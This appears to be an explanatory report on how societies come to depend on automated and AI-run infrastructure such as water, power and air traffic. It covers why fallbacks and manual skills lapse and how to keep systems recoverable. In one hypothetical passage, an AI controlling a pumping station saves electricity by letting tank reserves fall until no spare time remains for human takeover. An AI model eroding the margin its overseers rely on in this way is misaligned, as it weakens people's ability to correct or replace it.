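# Dependence on automated infrastructure: why backups lapse, what past failures show, and how to keep AI-run systems recoverable

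## Automated control, human override and fallback

Power grids, waterworks, railways, air traffic systems, telephone networks and hospitals rely on automated control systems, which are equipment and software that measure a process and adjust it without a person acting each time. These systems let a small staff run equipment spread over a whole region, and they hold a pressure or a voltage steadier than a person could by hand. But a society comes to depend on them to the extent that it cannot deliver the same service another way within the time people can go without it. Operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems, mostly to provide forecasts and advice, which is a new reason to ask what happens when a system stops or when people have to stop it.

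Override and fallback are easy to confuse. Override is a person's ability to stop or countermand an automated system. Fallback is another way of delivering the service, by hand or with a simpler machine, once that system is unavailable. When the fallback is manual operation, people do the automated system's work themselves. This often results in a degraded service, which continues at lower volume, speed or quality. A contingency plan sets out in advance who does what, and using what, when a system fails.

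### The control loop

A pumping station shows the principle (the figures are invented). It lifts treated drinking water into a 1,200-cubic-metre tank on a hill, and from there the water runs down to a town. A sensor measures the water level in the tank. A controller, which is a small rugged computer, compares the reading with two limits that an engineer has set. It starts the pump when the tank falls to 60 per cent and stops it at 95 per cent. The pump changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the loop repeats. The gap between the two limits keeps the pump from switching on and off every few minutes.

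Real installations stack such loops in layers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies describe these layers in their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is programmable equipment that acts on the physical world. Sensors, pumps and valves are at the bottom, with local controllers above them. Supervisory systems in the next layer display the readings on screens, and site-wide systems above those store the history and support maintenance. The ordinary business network is at the top.

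A control room operator supervises automated pumps by watching for unusual readings, answering alarms, raising the set levels ahead of a heatwave, and sending a crew when something breaks. Power grid operators have more to do. Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, a slide deck from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, divides their work into forecasting, scheduling, dispatching, collecting data, evaluating the state of the grid and transferring power. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that even regular weather can cause many alarms. Kroposki also cites the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when demand reached 69 gigawatts, 2 more than the figure for an extreme winter peak. Software handles most routine work, and operators are needed most in conditions that planners did not foresee.

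### Fixed rules, advice and action

The pump controller is fixed-rule automation. An engineer can read the rule, test it at every water level and know what it will do. Machine-learning software derives its own rule from past data. That rule may handle relationships too complex for anyone to write down, but it may also lose accuracy when conditions move away from the training data, which CISA calls drift. Conditions would change in this way if a new housing estate altered the town's pattern of demand.

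Dependence on AI is affected less by the technique used than by whether a person decides what to do with its output. An advisory system at the pumping station might forecast the next day's demand and suggest filling the tank overnight, when electricity is cheap, leaving the operator to accept or decline. A system that acts changes the start and stop levels itself. The same model can move from advising to acting once somebody connects its output to the controller. CISA urges caution with AI that acts, because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it, and advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. According to its guidance, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

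Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, draw finer lines. They describe four arrangements:

- full automation within preset safety limits;
- a supervisor who may interrupt;
- a gatekeeper who must approve each important action;
- a commander who sets the goals and limits within which the machine works.

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the step from human supervisor to human gatekeeper as crucial. A supervised machine carries on unless somebody objects, so if the operator is inattentive or overloaded, their silence counts as consent. A gatekeeper has to approve each action before it happens, which is safer for weighty decisions but too slow for decisions that must be made very quickly. They accept full automation for balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, since no person could react in time. People have to control such a function beforehand, through the limits that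 engineers build in.

### AI in power and water

Grid operators mostly use AI to forecast. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools that were in service that August. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and the other how much power large flexible consumers will draw, with forecasts ranging from the next two hours, in five-minute steps, to a week ahead. A third tool, to catch errors in market prices, was still in development. The fixed rules it would replace had missed some errors for more than six months. The document lists faster real-time optimisation and advice to operators during emergencies only as potential uses.

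California's grid operator worked with the software firm OATI to bring generative and "agentic" AI (software that can carry out steps of a task by itself) into its outage management system, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, an entry in a trade conference programme. Staff had spent long hours reviewing information about outages. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 engineering panel in Montreal on field experience with such tools. Neither source describes AI balancing the grid. A trade show and a vendor both have reason to be enthusiastic, so these accounts are better evidence that the software has been introduced than that it works well.

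The uses of AI that come closest to direct control are modest, and far short of running a whole grid. CISA notes that some modern local controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing load and keeping equipment in a known safe state. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption is growing quickly in forecasting and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control.

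There is less evidence on water utilities. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) found no current or near-term example of AI in the water sector's control systems in government and academic sources, though they warned that some of those sources were dated. They also found no explicit case of generative AI in operational technology in any sector they examined. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe, in general terms, crawling robots, drones and underwater vehicles that inspect water and wastewater structures. Such inspection is advisory, because a person decides what to do about any crack the robot reports.

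### The FAA's SMART tool

The most prominent recent case is in transport. In June 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth $875 million, according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. The FAA began using the company's product, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), around Washington on 21 September. SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity and suggest other routes before congestion builds. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to cut delays, not to improve safety.

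SMART, the FAA's AI air traffic tool, advises planners. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act. Controllers, who keep aircraft safely apart, use separate systems.

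On 10 November the FAA extended the SMART tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. The agency said SMART had by then helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That comes to about 30 hours of flying time in seven weeks, a small sample for judging a national system. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that 24 members of Congress objected that the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. At a hearing on 1 December the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said that validation with airlines was still under way, and he named no specific benchmarks when a member pressed him for them. The controllers' union said at the launch that it had taken no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators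 turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

The same lawmakers asked what redundancies would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed, as CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports. (The FAA has ruled out the tool as a contributor to the telecommunications failure behind the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.) For now, planners could plausibly go back to the methods they used in the summer of 2026. Two changes could weaken that fallback and make SMART hard to do without, even if it only ever advises. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists room for new airlines and cargo operators as a benefit, and if airlines fill that room, the old methods will have to handle more traffic than they ever did. SMART is also part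 of a larger project to replace the FAA's legacy traffic flow system, and planners won't be able to return to the older software once the agency retires it.

### Why a stop button is not a fallback

Suppose the level sensor at the pumping station sticks at 50 per cent. The controller keeps the pump running, and the tank overflows until an operator presses stop. The override has worked, but the town is still drawing 120 cubic metres of water an hour, which will empty the full tank in ten hours. Unless somebody can run the pump without the faulty sensor, the town will then run out of water.

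Some machines can stop for a while, as a train can stand in a station. A water supply or power grid has to keep running, so after an override, staff have limited time to find another way to run it. CISA tells owners to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and to write into their incident plans how staff would bypass or replace the AI. Sharma and Pursiainen, who also review the EU's rules on human oversight, conclude that override alone is not enough.

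A working fallback needs independent equipment, enough people, practised skill, usable records, and time to switch. None of these makes up for the lack of another, so a spare pump is no use if nobody can start it.

At the station, independent equipment means a hand switch wired around the controller, a gauge that a person can read by eye, and a diesel pump in case the mains fail. A second controller with the same software is a weaker safeguard, because one faulty update could stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and its backup. A "manual" button on the control-room screen has the same weakness, because it stops working if the screen fails.

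The staff who take over must be employed, within reach and free to come. They also need to have done the job before. Starting a diesel pump and opening valves slowly enough to avoid a pressure surge that bursts the main are simple tasks for someone who did them last month. CISA warns that staff may lose such manual skills through heavy reliance on AI. Staff also need a current map of the valves, the normal levels, the telephone numbers and the location of the keys, recorded on paper or on a device that does not need the failed network.

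The time requirement can be checked with arithmetic. The worst moment for the controller to fail is just before it would have started the pump, when the tank is at 60 per cent and holds 720 cubic metres, or six hours of supply. If the control room takes an hour to notice, and the crew takes an hour to drive there and another to start the pump by hand, pumping resumes after three hours, with three hours of supply left. The same plan fails if the fault strikes three identical stations at once and one crew serves them all. The crew needs two more hours for each additional station, so it starts the second pump at hour five and the third at hour seven, an hour after the third tank has run dry.

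Optimisation can use up the same margin without any fault. If an AI with direct control learned to save electricity by letting the tank fall to 30 per cent before refilling it, the reserve just before each refill would be only three hours, exactly what the crew needs for a single station. The taps would run as before and the electricity bill would fall, but the fallback would no longer have any spare time.

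### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether real organisations meet these five requirements. Theory can explain why people and institutions would let a fallback lapse, but not how often they do. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the effect of a reliable aid on how carefully people check it, though usually with simulated tasks and low stakes. Accident investigations reconstruct in detail what operators saw and did, but they cover only cases that ended badly and so miss the takeovers that went smoothly. Outages show whether a backup was actually independent. Forced returns to manual work, for instance after a cyberattack, come closest to a direct test because they show how much service people kept going and for how long. The record of deployed AI bears most directly on the newest systems, but it is short and depends heavily on what developers and operators choose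 to publish. Audits and surveys can cover many organisations at once, but they may count documents instead of assessing abilities. Exercises do test abilities, though they are generally scheduled for a convenient time.

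## Why organisations and governments let backups lapse

Whether an organisation keeps a fallback depends on what it costs, and also on who pays for it and who loses when it is missing. A fallback costs money every year and earns nothing in a year without a failure, but the same is true of fire insurance, which people keep buying, so cost alone does not explain why fallbacks lapse.

### Who pays and who loses

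Suppose a water company keeps hand switches, a diesel pump and a trained crew on call in case the automated system that controls its pumps fails. This fallback costs $2 million a year (all figures in this example are invented). Each year the control system has a 2 per cent chance of failing badly. Such a failure would cost the region $300 million without the fallback and $50 million with it, counting repairs, closed businesses and illness. The fallback therefore saves society $250 million per failure, which averages $5 million a year, or $3 million after paying for the fallback.

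The company bears only a fifth of the loss, through repairs, refunds and fines, and its customers bear the rest. Keeping the fallback would cost it $2 million a year and save it only $1 million, so it drops the fallback even if its managers are careful and well informed.

On the same figures, the fallback pays for itself for society if the yearly chance of failure is at least 0.8 per cent ($2 million divided by $250 million). For the company, whose share of the avoided loss is $50 million, the chance would have to be at least 4 per cent. The true chance of 2 per cent lies between the two, so the public would want the fallback but the company would not. The company would change its mind if it had to bear more than two-fifths of the loss, or if somebody paid it a little over $1 million a year to keep the fallback.

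Real companies may weigh losses more or less heavily than this one. A company that fears for its reputation acts as if its share of the loss were larger. A company that would go bankrupt partway through a disaster can ignore any further losses.

### Learning from quiet years

In practice the company does not know the chance is 2 per cent and has to estimate it from experience. One simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of a failure next year as 1/(n+2) after n years without one. The rule assumes that, before the company has any experience, every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

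For a new system the estimate is one half, so the company keeps its fallback. After 8 quiet years the estimate is 10 per cent, and after 23 it is exactly 4 per cent, the company's break-even point. After 24 it is 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent, and the company drops the fallback. If the true chance is 2 per cent, the probability of 24 years without a failure is 0.98 to the power of 24, or about 62 per cent. About 62 of 100 such companies could therefore be expected to drop their fallbacks after 24 years, all in the same year if they had automated in the same year.

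When the company drops the fallback, its estimate of 3.8 per cent is still nearly double the true chance. It drops the fallback because most of the loss falls on others, and it would have done so at the start had it known the true figure. A company that bore the whole loss would keep the fallback until it had seen 124 quiet years in a row, and the probability of such a run is only about 8 per cent. In this example, then, quiet years rarely lead a company to drop a worthwhile fallback if it bears the whole loss, but they usually do if it bears only a fifth.

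Few managers use Laplace's rule, but the example assumes only that their confidence grows with each year without trouble. It leaves out changes in the fallback, such as the crew's loss of practice, which would make the fallback less useful by year 24 than in year one.

### What voters reward

A government ought to do better than the company, since it answers to everyone who would bear the loss. Whether it does depends partly on what voters reward. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied what voters reward in the case of floods, storms and other natural disasters in the United States. They combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for the country's 3,141 counties (excluding Alaska, which does not report votes by county) over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their model compared each county with itself over time,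 so its lasting political leanings could not produce the result, and also removed national swings.

Voters rewarded spending on relief after disasters. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated, based on a 1 per cent rise in relief nationwide, that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government also spent far more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

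Preparedness was nevertheless better value for money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and depreciation. The margin of error for the first figure runs from under $2 to about $13. Both figures are also averages over projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project in line would probably prevent less damage per dollar.

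Why voters ignore preparedness is less clear. They did not respond more strongly to spending in the year before an election, so a short memory for spending is an unlikely explanation. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Preparedness mostly pays for shared benefits too. It also has a handicap that the study could not measure, which is that nobody can see the damage that did not happen. (People who look back on the costly computer repairs before the year 2000 have the same difficulty.)

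Disasters draw attention to preparedness, but apparently not for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, so the actual drop was probably smaller. Work on the levees had also been delayed after an earlier disaster, Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government planned to finish improving them by 1978, then postponed completion to 1991 and later to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

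Other research suggests that voters are more attentive. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish leaders for severe weather damage but respond far more strongly to what those leaders do about it. This finding concerns the response to a disaster, not the preparation for one. Visible preparation may also earn votes. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The change in the Democratic share of the vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 per cent higher in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

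None of this research concerns automated systems. By analogy, voters probably reward politicians no more for funding a manual fallback at a waterworks than for funding a levee, because the fallback is less visible.

### Plans that only reassure

A company or government that will not pay for a working fallback can still write a contingency plan, which costs far less. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls some of these plans "fantasy documents". They set out a response to a disaster that nobody knows how to manage, and have no real chance of working. Organisations use them to persuade regulators, courts and the public that the danger is under control.

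Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, describes a US Postal Service plan for nuclear war that named lines of command, replacements for dead managers and available transport. In the early 1980s members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters, pay bills or read the mail. A more ordinary case is planning to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident. Moving hundreds of thousands of people takes a long time even if nobody panics, and a plan has to assume that emergency workers will stay at their posts while their own families are in danger.

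Planners produce such documents by adapting procedures for events they know. An electricity company, for example, regularly deals with storm damage and has sound procedures for it. It has almost no experience of reactor accidents, so it uses those procedures as a model and treats the two events as alike. This makes an unknown risk look familiar and manageable. According to Guillén, Clarke sees the plans as the outcome of conflicts among companies, regulators, local governments, courts, consultants and protest groups, not of a conspiracy of managers. A plan can settle such a conflict whether or not it would work.

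A contingency plan for an automated system can go wrong in the same way. "Staff will revert to manual operation" is realistic when one pump fails, because a crew is free to drive there. If every pump in the region fails, the company will not have enough crews to operate them all by hand. A regulator who checks only that the company has a plan will miss this problem.

Such plans may do harm, but this is less certain. Guillén notes that Clarke wavers between saying that they change nothing in an organisation's daily work and saying that they make people less vigilant. Guillén suspects the second is right, but thinks the book does not settle the matter. Clarke's dozen or so cases show that fantasy documents exist, but not how common they are. He also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage, so his argument is not a reason to stop planning.

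### Why going back costs more than staying

An organisation that drops a fallback may later regret it, but restoring the fallback usually costs more than keeping it would have. Old control panels are scrapped, and their manufacturers stop making parts. Staff who lose their jobs find other work, and the people who trained them may also have left. Contracts can also tie the organisation to its new supplier for years, as with the FAA's SMART tool, where the term is 12 years.

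Suppose the water company would have to spend $20 million to rebuild its fallback after dropping it. At 5 per cent interest, that adds $1 million a year to the $2 million running cost and raises the company's break-even point from 4 to 6 per cent. If the first failure comes in year 35, the estimated chance of another the following year rises to 2/37, or 5.4 per cent, under Laplace's rule. At that estimate, the company would keep a fallback it still had but would not rebuild one it had dropped. Rebuilding would still be worthwhile for society, whose break-even point has risen only to 1.2 per cent.

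Returning to a backup can be even harder when the AI is bought in, because the organisation may never have owned the part it needs to replace. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes this problem in British finance, where about three quarters of firms were using AI by late 2024. It focuses on substitutability, which is how quickly and fully one component or supplier can be replaced by another. A bank could run an accurate, fair and well-documented model and still depend entirely on one outside provider, with no rehearsed way to carry on if that provider withdrew or changed the model. When many banks choose the same provider, no bank can see or remove the shared dependence on its own.

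Shelby also suggests why nobody inside the bank might notice. Data scientists and model-risk staff judge whether a model is trustworthy, while a separate team plans for service interruptions, and the two rarely share a register of what the bank depends on. Shelby infers this from how firms divide up work and doesn't count how many lack a fallback. If the argument is right, some banks never decided to do without a fallback, but bought a service and let the old process go without asking anyone what would replace it.

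### The case against backups

Letting a fallback lapse is sometimes the right choice, because the money could do more good elsewhere. The $2 million a year spent on the fallback might instead replace corroded water mains and avoid $8 million a year of damage, compared with the fallback's $5 million. If the company has only $2 million to spend, it should start with the mains. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that governments may spend too much on some visible protections, such as airline security. But this reasoning justifies dropping the fallback only if the company puts the money to the better use, rather than simply reporting lower costs.

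Manual operation can also be more dangerous than the automation it replaces. People working by hand are slower, make mistakes and may have to stand next to machinery they normally run from a control room. In the water company's case, if accidents and interruptions from realistic practice on live pumps cost more than $3 million a year, they would outweigh the fallback's benefit to society. The fallback would also stop being worthwhile if manual operation during a real failure went so badly that the region still lost more than $200 million. Some tasks, such as balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds, have no manual version, so the fallback has to be a simpler machine or a safe way to stop. The danger of manual work is a reason to choose the fallback carefully, but it only sometimes justifies having none.

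Backups can themselves cause failures, which is the most awkward objection to them. Sagan (2004) made this case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, when many Americans wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Engineers call a system "redundant" when more than one component can do the same job. Sagan argued that adding redundant components can backfire in three ways: one component's failure may disable the others, people may relax because they expect somebody else to act, and an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

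Aircraft engines illustrate the first of these. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures knock out all the other engines too, for instance through fire. If each engine also failed on 1 in 1,000 flights, a rate invented for this example, and the aircraft could fly on one engine, a single-engined aircraft would lose all power on 10 flights in 10,000. With two engines the figure would fall to about 8, because one can usually take over from the other. It would rise to about 12 with three engines and 16 with four, because each extra engine is another possible source of a catastrophic fire. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more.

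More generally, *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* calculates how much redundancy is still worth having as common-cause failures become more prevalent, and then adds the cost of the extra components to the calculation.

Sagan's example of greater risk-taking is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The joint had two rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, supported postponing it. All four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had affected both rings. Sagan's reading is contested, since the official inquiry stressed pressure to launch and the sociologist Diane Vaughan stressed NASA's rules for accepting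 risk.

An idle backup can break without anybody noticing. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) cites the rudder control of the Boeing 737, in which one sliding part did most of the work and a second was held in reserve. In 1995 the FAA warned that the reserve part could fail silently and leave an aircraft "a single failure away from disaster" for long periods. Downer adds that every backup needs a device to detect the fault and make the switch. Backing up that device would require another to manage the pair, so at some point engineers have to rely on a single part.

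Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that there was no public data on how strong the effects were. Sagan had illustrated the second effect, relaxed effort, with a model in which each new guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so that a force of six is useless. When Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the force became far more effective than it ever did in Sagan's version and never collapsed. Bunn suggested that exercises with mock attackers could provide at least limited data on the effects, which could improve the computer models used to help set the number of guards.

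Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three effects in *How a System Backfires*. Adding guards made security worse when it brought in infiltrators faster than managers could screen them. Relaxed effort wasted money and made that problem worse. Greater risk-taking alone did not make the system backfire. This simulation also rests on assumed relationships, so it shows what could happen but not how often.

For a water company, the benefit of a hand switch and a diesel pump seems to far outweigh the risk that staff will make less effort or the risk from infiltrators. Overconfidence is a more serious risk because managers who trust the diesel pump may let the tank run so low that the crew can't start the pump in time.

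### When dropping a backup is reasonable

Shelby's question about substitutability is a good place to start, because a service may need no fallback of its own if customers can easily get it elsewhere or do without it for a week. Brooker (2019) sets out four conditions that help to judge whether other services need one.

 

Brooker, an engineer writing about replicated computer systems, argues that redundancy improves availability only if it adds less risk than it removes and the system can run in a degraded state, tell healthy components from faulty ones, and return to full redundancy afterwards. The third engine that Boeing left off the 777, for example, would have added at least as much risk as it removed. A backup that fails any of these conditions needs to be repaired or removed, because keeping it as it is provides only false reassurance.

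For a backup that works, the comparison should include everyone's losses and the cost of going back. The water company could reasonably drop its fallback if the yearly chance of failure were clearly below society's break-even point of 0.8 per cent. Years without a failure can hardly establish that on their own. At 95 per cent confidence, 24 such years are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 12 per cent, and it would take about 373 such years to rule out a chance of 0.8 per cent or more. Four hundred similar stations could supply that much experience in a single year, but only if their failures were independent, and stations running the same software can all fail at the same time.

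The company therefore needs other evidence, such as equipment tests, near-miss records and trials of the fallback. If the evidence remains unclear, it can cut costs in stages. It might share an on-call crew with a neighbouring company but keep its own hand switches, valve maps and diesel pump, which cost little to store and would be expensive to replace.

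## Why reliable automation leaves people less able to take over

A company that keeps its hand switches and diesel pump also needs people who can use them. Those people can lose their skill even if nobody cuts the budget, because a control system that rarely fails gives them little practice. This loss of skill is called skill decay. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that it is one of several ways in which automating an industrial process makes its operators' job harder. Her argument draws on earlier studies rather than a new experiment.

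### What automation leaves to the operator

Designers who think of operators as unreliable automate everything they know how to specify. Operators are left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which may have little to do with one another. They mostly watch the machine and, when it goes wrong, take over or call somebody more experienced. Some of the faults come from the designers' own mistakes, so designers still depend on the operators they tried to replace.

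Taking over requires skills that watching does not exercise. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. After years of watching, a former expert may perform like a novice, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from the last correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and a classroom course can't replace it, because people build that knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained by controlling the process by hand, which later generations would not have.

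People are bad at monitoring. Even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators also become complacent and check an automated system less because it has usually been right. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem arises when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning as fast as it runs, and can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable.

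By the time an operator is called to take over, something has already gone wrong, so the process probably needs unusual handling by somebody more skilled and less busy than average. Operators of manual plants used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator just summoned by an alarm may have to act without that preparation.

### Bainbridge's remedies

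Bainbridge's advice depends on how easily the process can be stopped and how fast it can go wrong. If stopping is cheap and simple, the plant should stop automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For cases in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking.

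Operators could keep their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Written procedures cannot cover unforeseen faults either. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

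Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a water main leaks, for example, the pump runs longer and the tank level stays normal until the leak exceeds what the pump can supply. The controller should therefore also report unusual corrections. Bainbridge also endorsed a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to their own displays, so that operators can still see them if the computer fails.

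Software that only gives advice has the same problem. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice at working out the steps. Planners who accept a forecasting tool's suggestions every day could therefore lose the ability to plan without it, even though they make every decision.

These remedies cost money, and Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely fail, may need the greatest investment in training. A company that judges its fallback by the number of years without a failure will tend to invest less as failures become rarer. The remedies may also work less well than hoped. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make its problem worse, applying it to training, procedures and design.

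### Complexity and tight coupling

An operator's chances of taking over successfully also depend on the system. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and by how tightly they are coupled. In a system with interactive complexity, separate failures can combine in ways that nobody expected. Such systems have shared components, feedback loops and controls that affect one another, and their operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. In a tightly coupled system, steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay. There is little slack, and operators can use only the substitutes that designers provided in advance. People running a loosely coupled system can wait, change the order or improvise.

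Interactive complexity lengthens the time people need to take over, because they have to understand the failure first, and tight coupling shortens the time they have. The pumping station described earlier has at least six hours of water in reserve, and its crew needs three hours to restore pumping. Suppose that new software coordinates several stations, so that a fault at one can show up as a strange reading at another, and the crew needs two more hours to find the cause. The crew now takes five hours and still finishes in time. If the software also lets the tank fall to a three-hour reserve to save electricity, the taps run dry for two hours, which neither change would have caused alone.

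Safeguards can make a system more complex. Perrow gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Readers can learn from his cases without accepting that catastrophe is built into such systems, according to *Normal Accidents*, a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Engineers and managers can also reduce complexity and tight coupling, as they did in air traffic control with better organisation and equipment.

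### From the control room to society

Bainbridge noted that an operator who calls a supervisor gains nothing if the supervisor is out of practice too. The same is true of organizations, since a waterworks that has lost its manual skills can hire people from another waterworks, but not if every waterworks has automated and the colleges have stopped teaching those skills. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to reassess how her argument applies to a society highly dependent on complex technology.

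Skills may start to disappear before a task is automated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment", because firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to spend money or years learning it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes the AI more necessary.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that even after an organisation withdraws an AI system, it may still be short of skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in human judgement. This is a plausible extension of Bainbridge's argument, but neither of Frimpong's two case studies documents a loss of skill.

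Unlike a single operator, a society can divide the work. It needs only enough people in the right places who know how to restart a power grid and practice doing it. A general decline in skill is therefore less dangerous than it sounds if those people remain, but average skill is a poor guide to whether they do.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned the argument about society into a mathematical model. Its two variables both run from 0 to 1. Capability, H, is how close people are to full competence. Delegation, D, is the share of tasks they hand to AI. A fixed number, K, stands for the AI's own capability on the same scale. Two equations give the rates at which H and D change:

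dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, competence rises as people learn and falls as they forget. People learn at a rate α, but only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. Learning is slow near full competence because little remains to learn, and also near zero because new skills build on old ones. A small constant ε, set at 0.01, makes it possible to relearn even from zero competence. People forget at a rate β, in proportion to how much they know and how much they delegate.

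In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (the γ term) and when others are delegating (the δ term, where D̄ is the average level of delegation). Delegation makes people less capable, which widens the gap between them and the AI, so they delegate more. As long as K is below 1, the model has two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all capability.

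Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation and an AI that was unavailable in 5 per cent of the steps. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to under 0.05 at 0.95. The decline was steepest at a K of about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold K*. The "paradox" is that a better AI leaves people worse off when it is unavailable. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

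#### Reliability and practice

The simulation also quantifies Bainbridge's final irony. With K at 0.9 and an AI that never failed, capability ended at 0.127. When the AI was unavailable in a quarter of the steps, capability ended at 0.346, 2.7 times as high, because each failure forced people to practise. Park and colleagues conclude that perfect reliability maximises people's long-term vulnerability.

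The model behind this conclusion measures only how well people cope once the AI has failed, and leaves out the harm the failures cause. Suppose capability equals the share of a service that people could deliver by hand. If the AI fails 5 per cent of the time, capability is 0.16, so the public loses 84 per cent of the service during failures, or about 4 per cent overall. If it fails 25 per cent of the time, the public loses only 65 per cent of the service during failures, but about 16 per cent overall. Making a system less reliable is therefore a bad way to keep people in practice. Bainbridge had already advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it.

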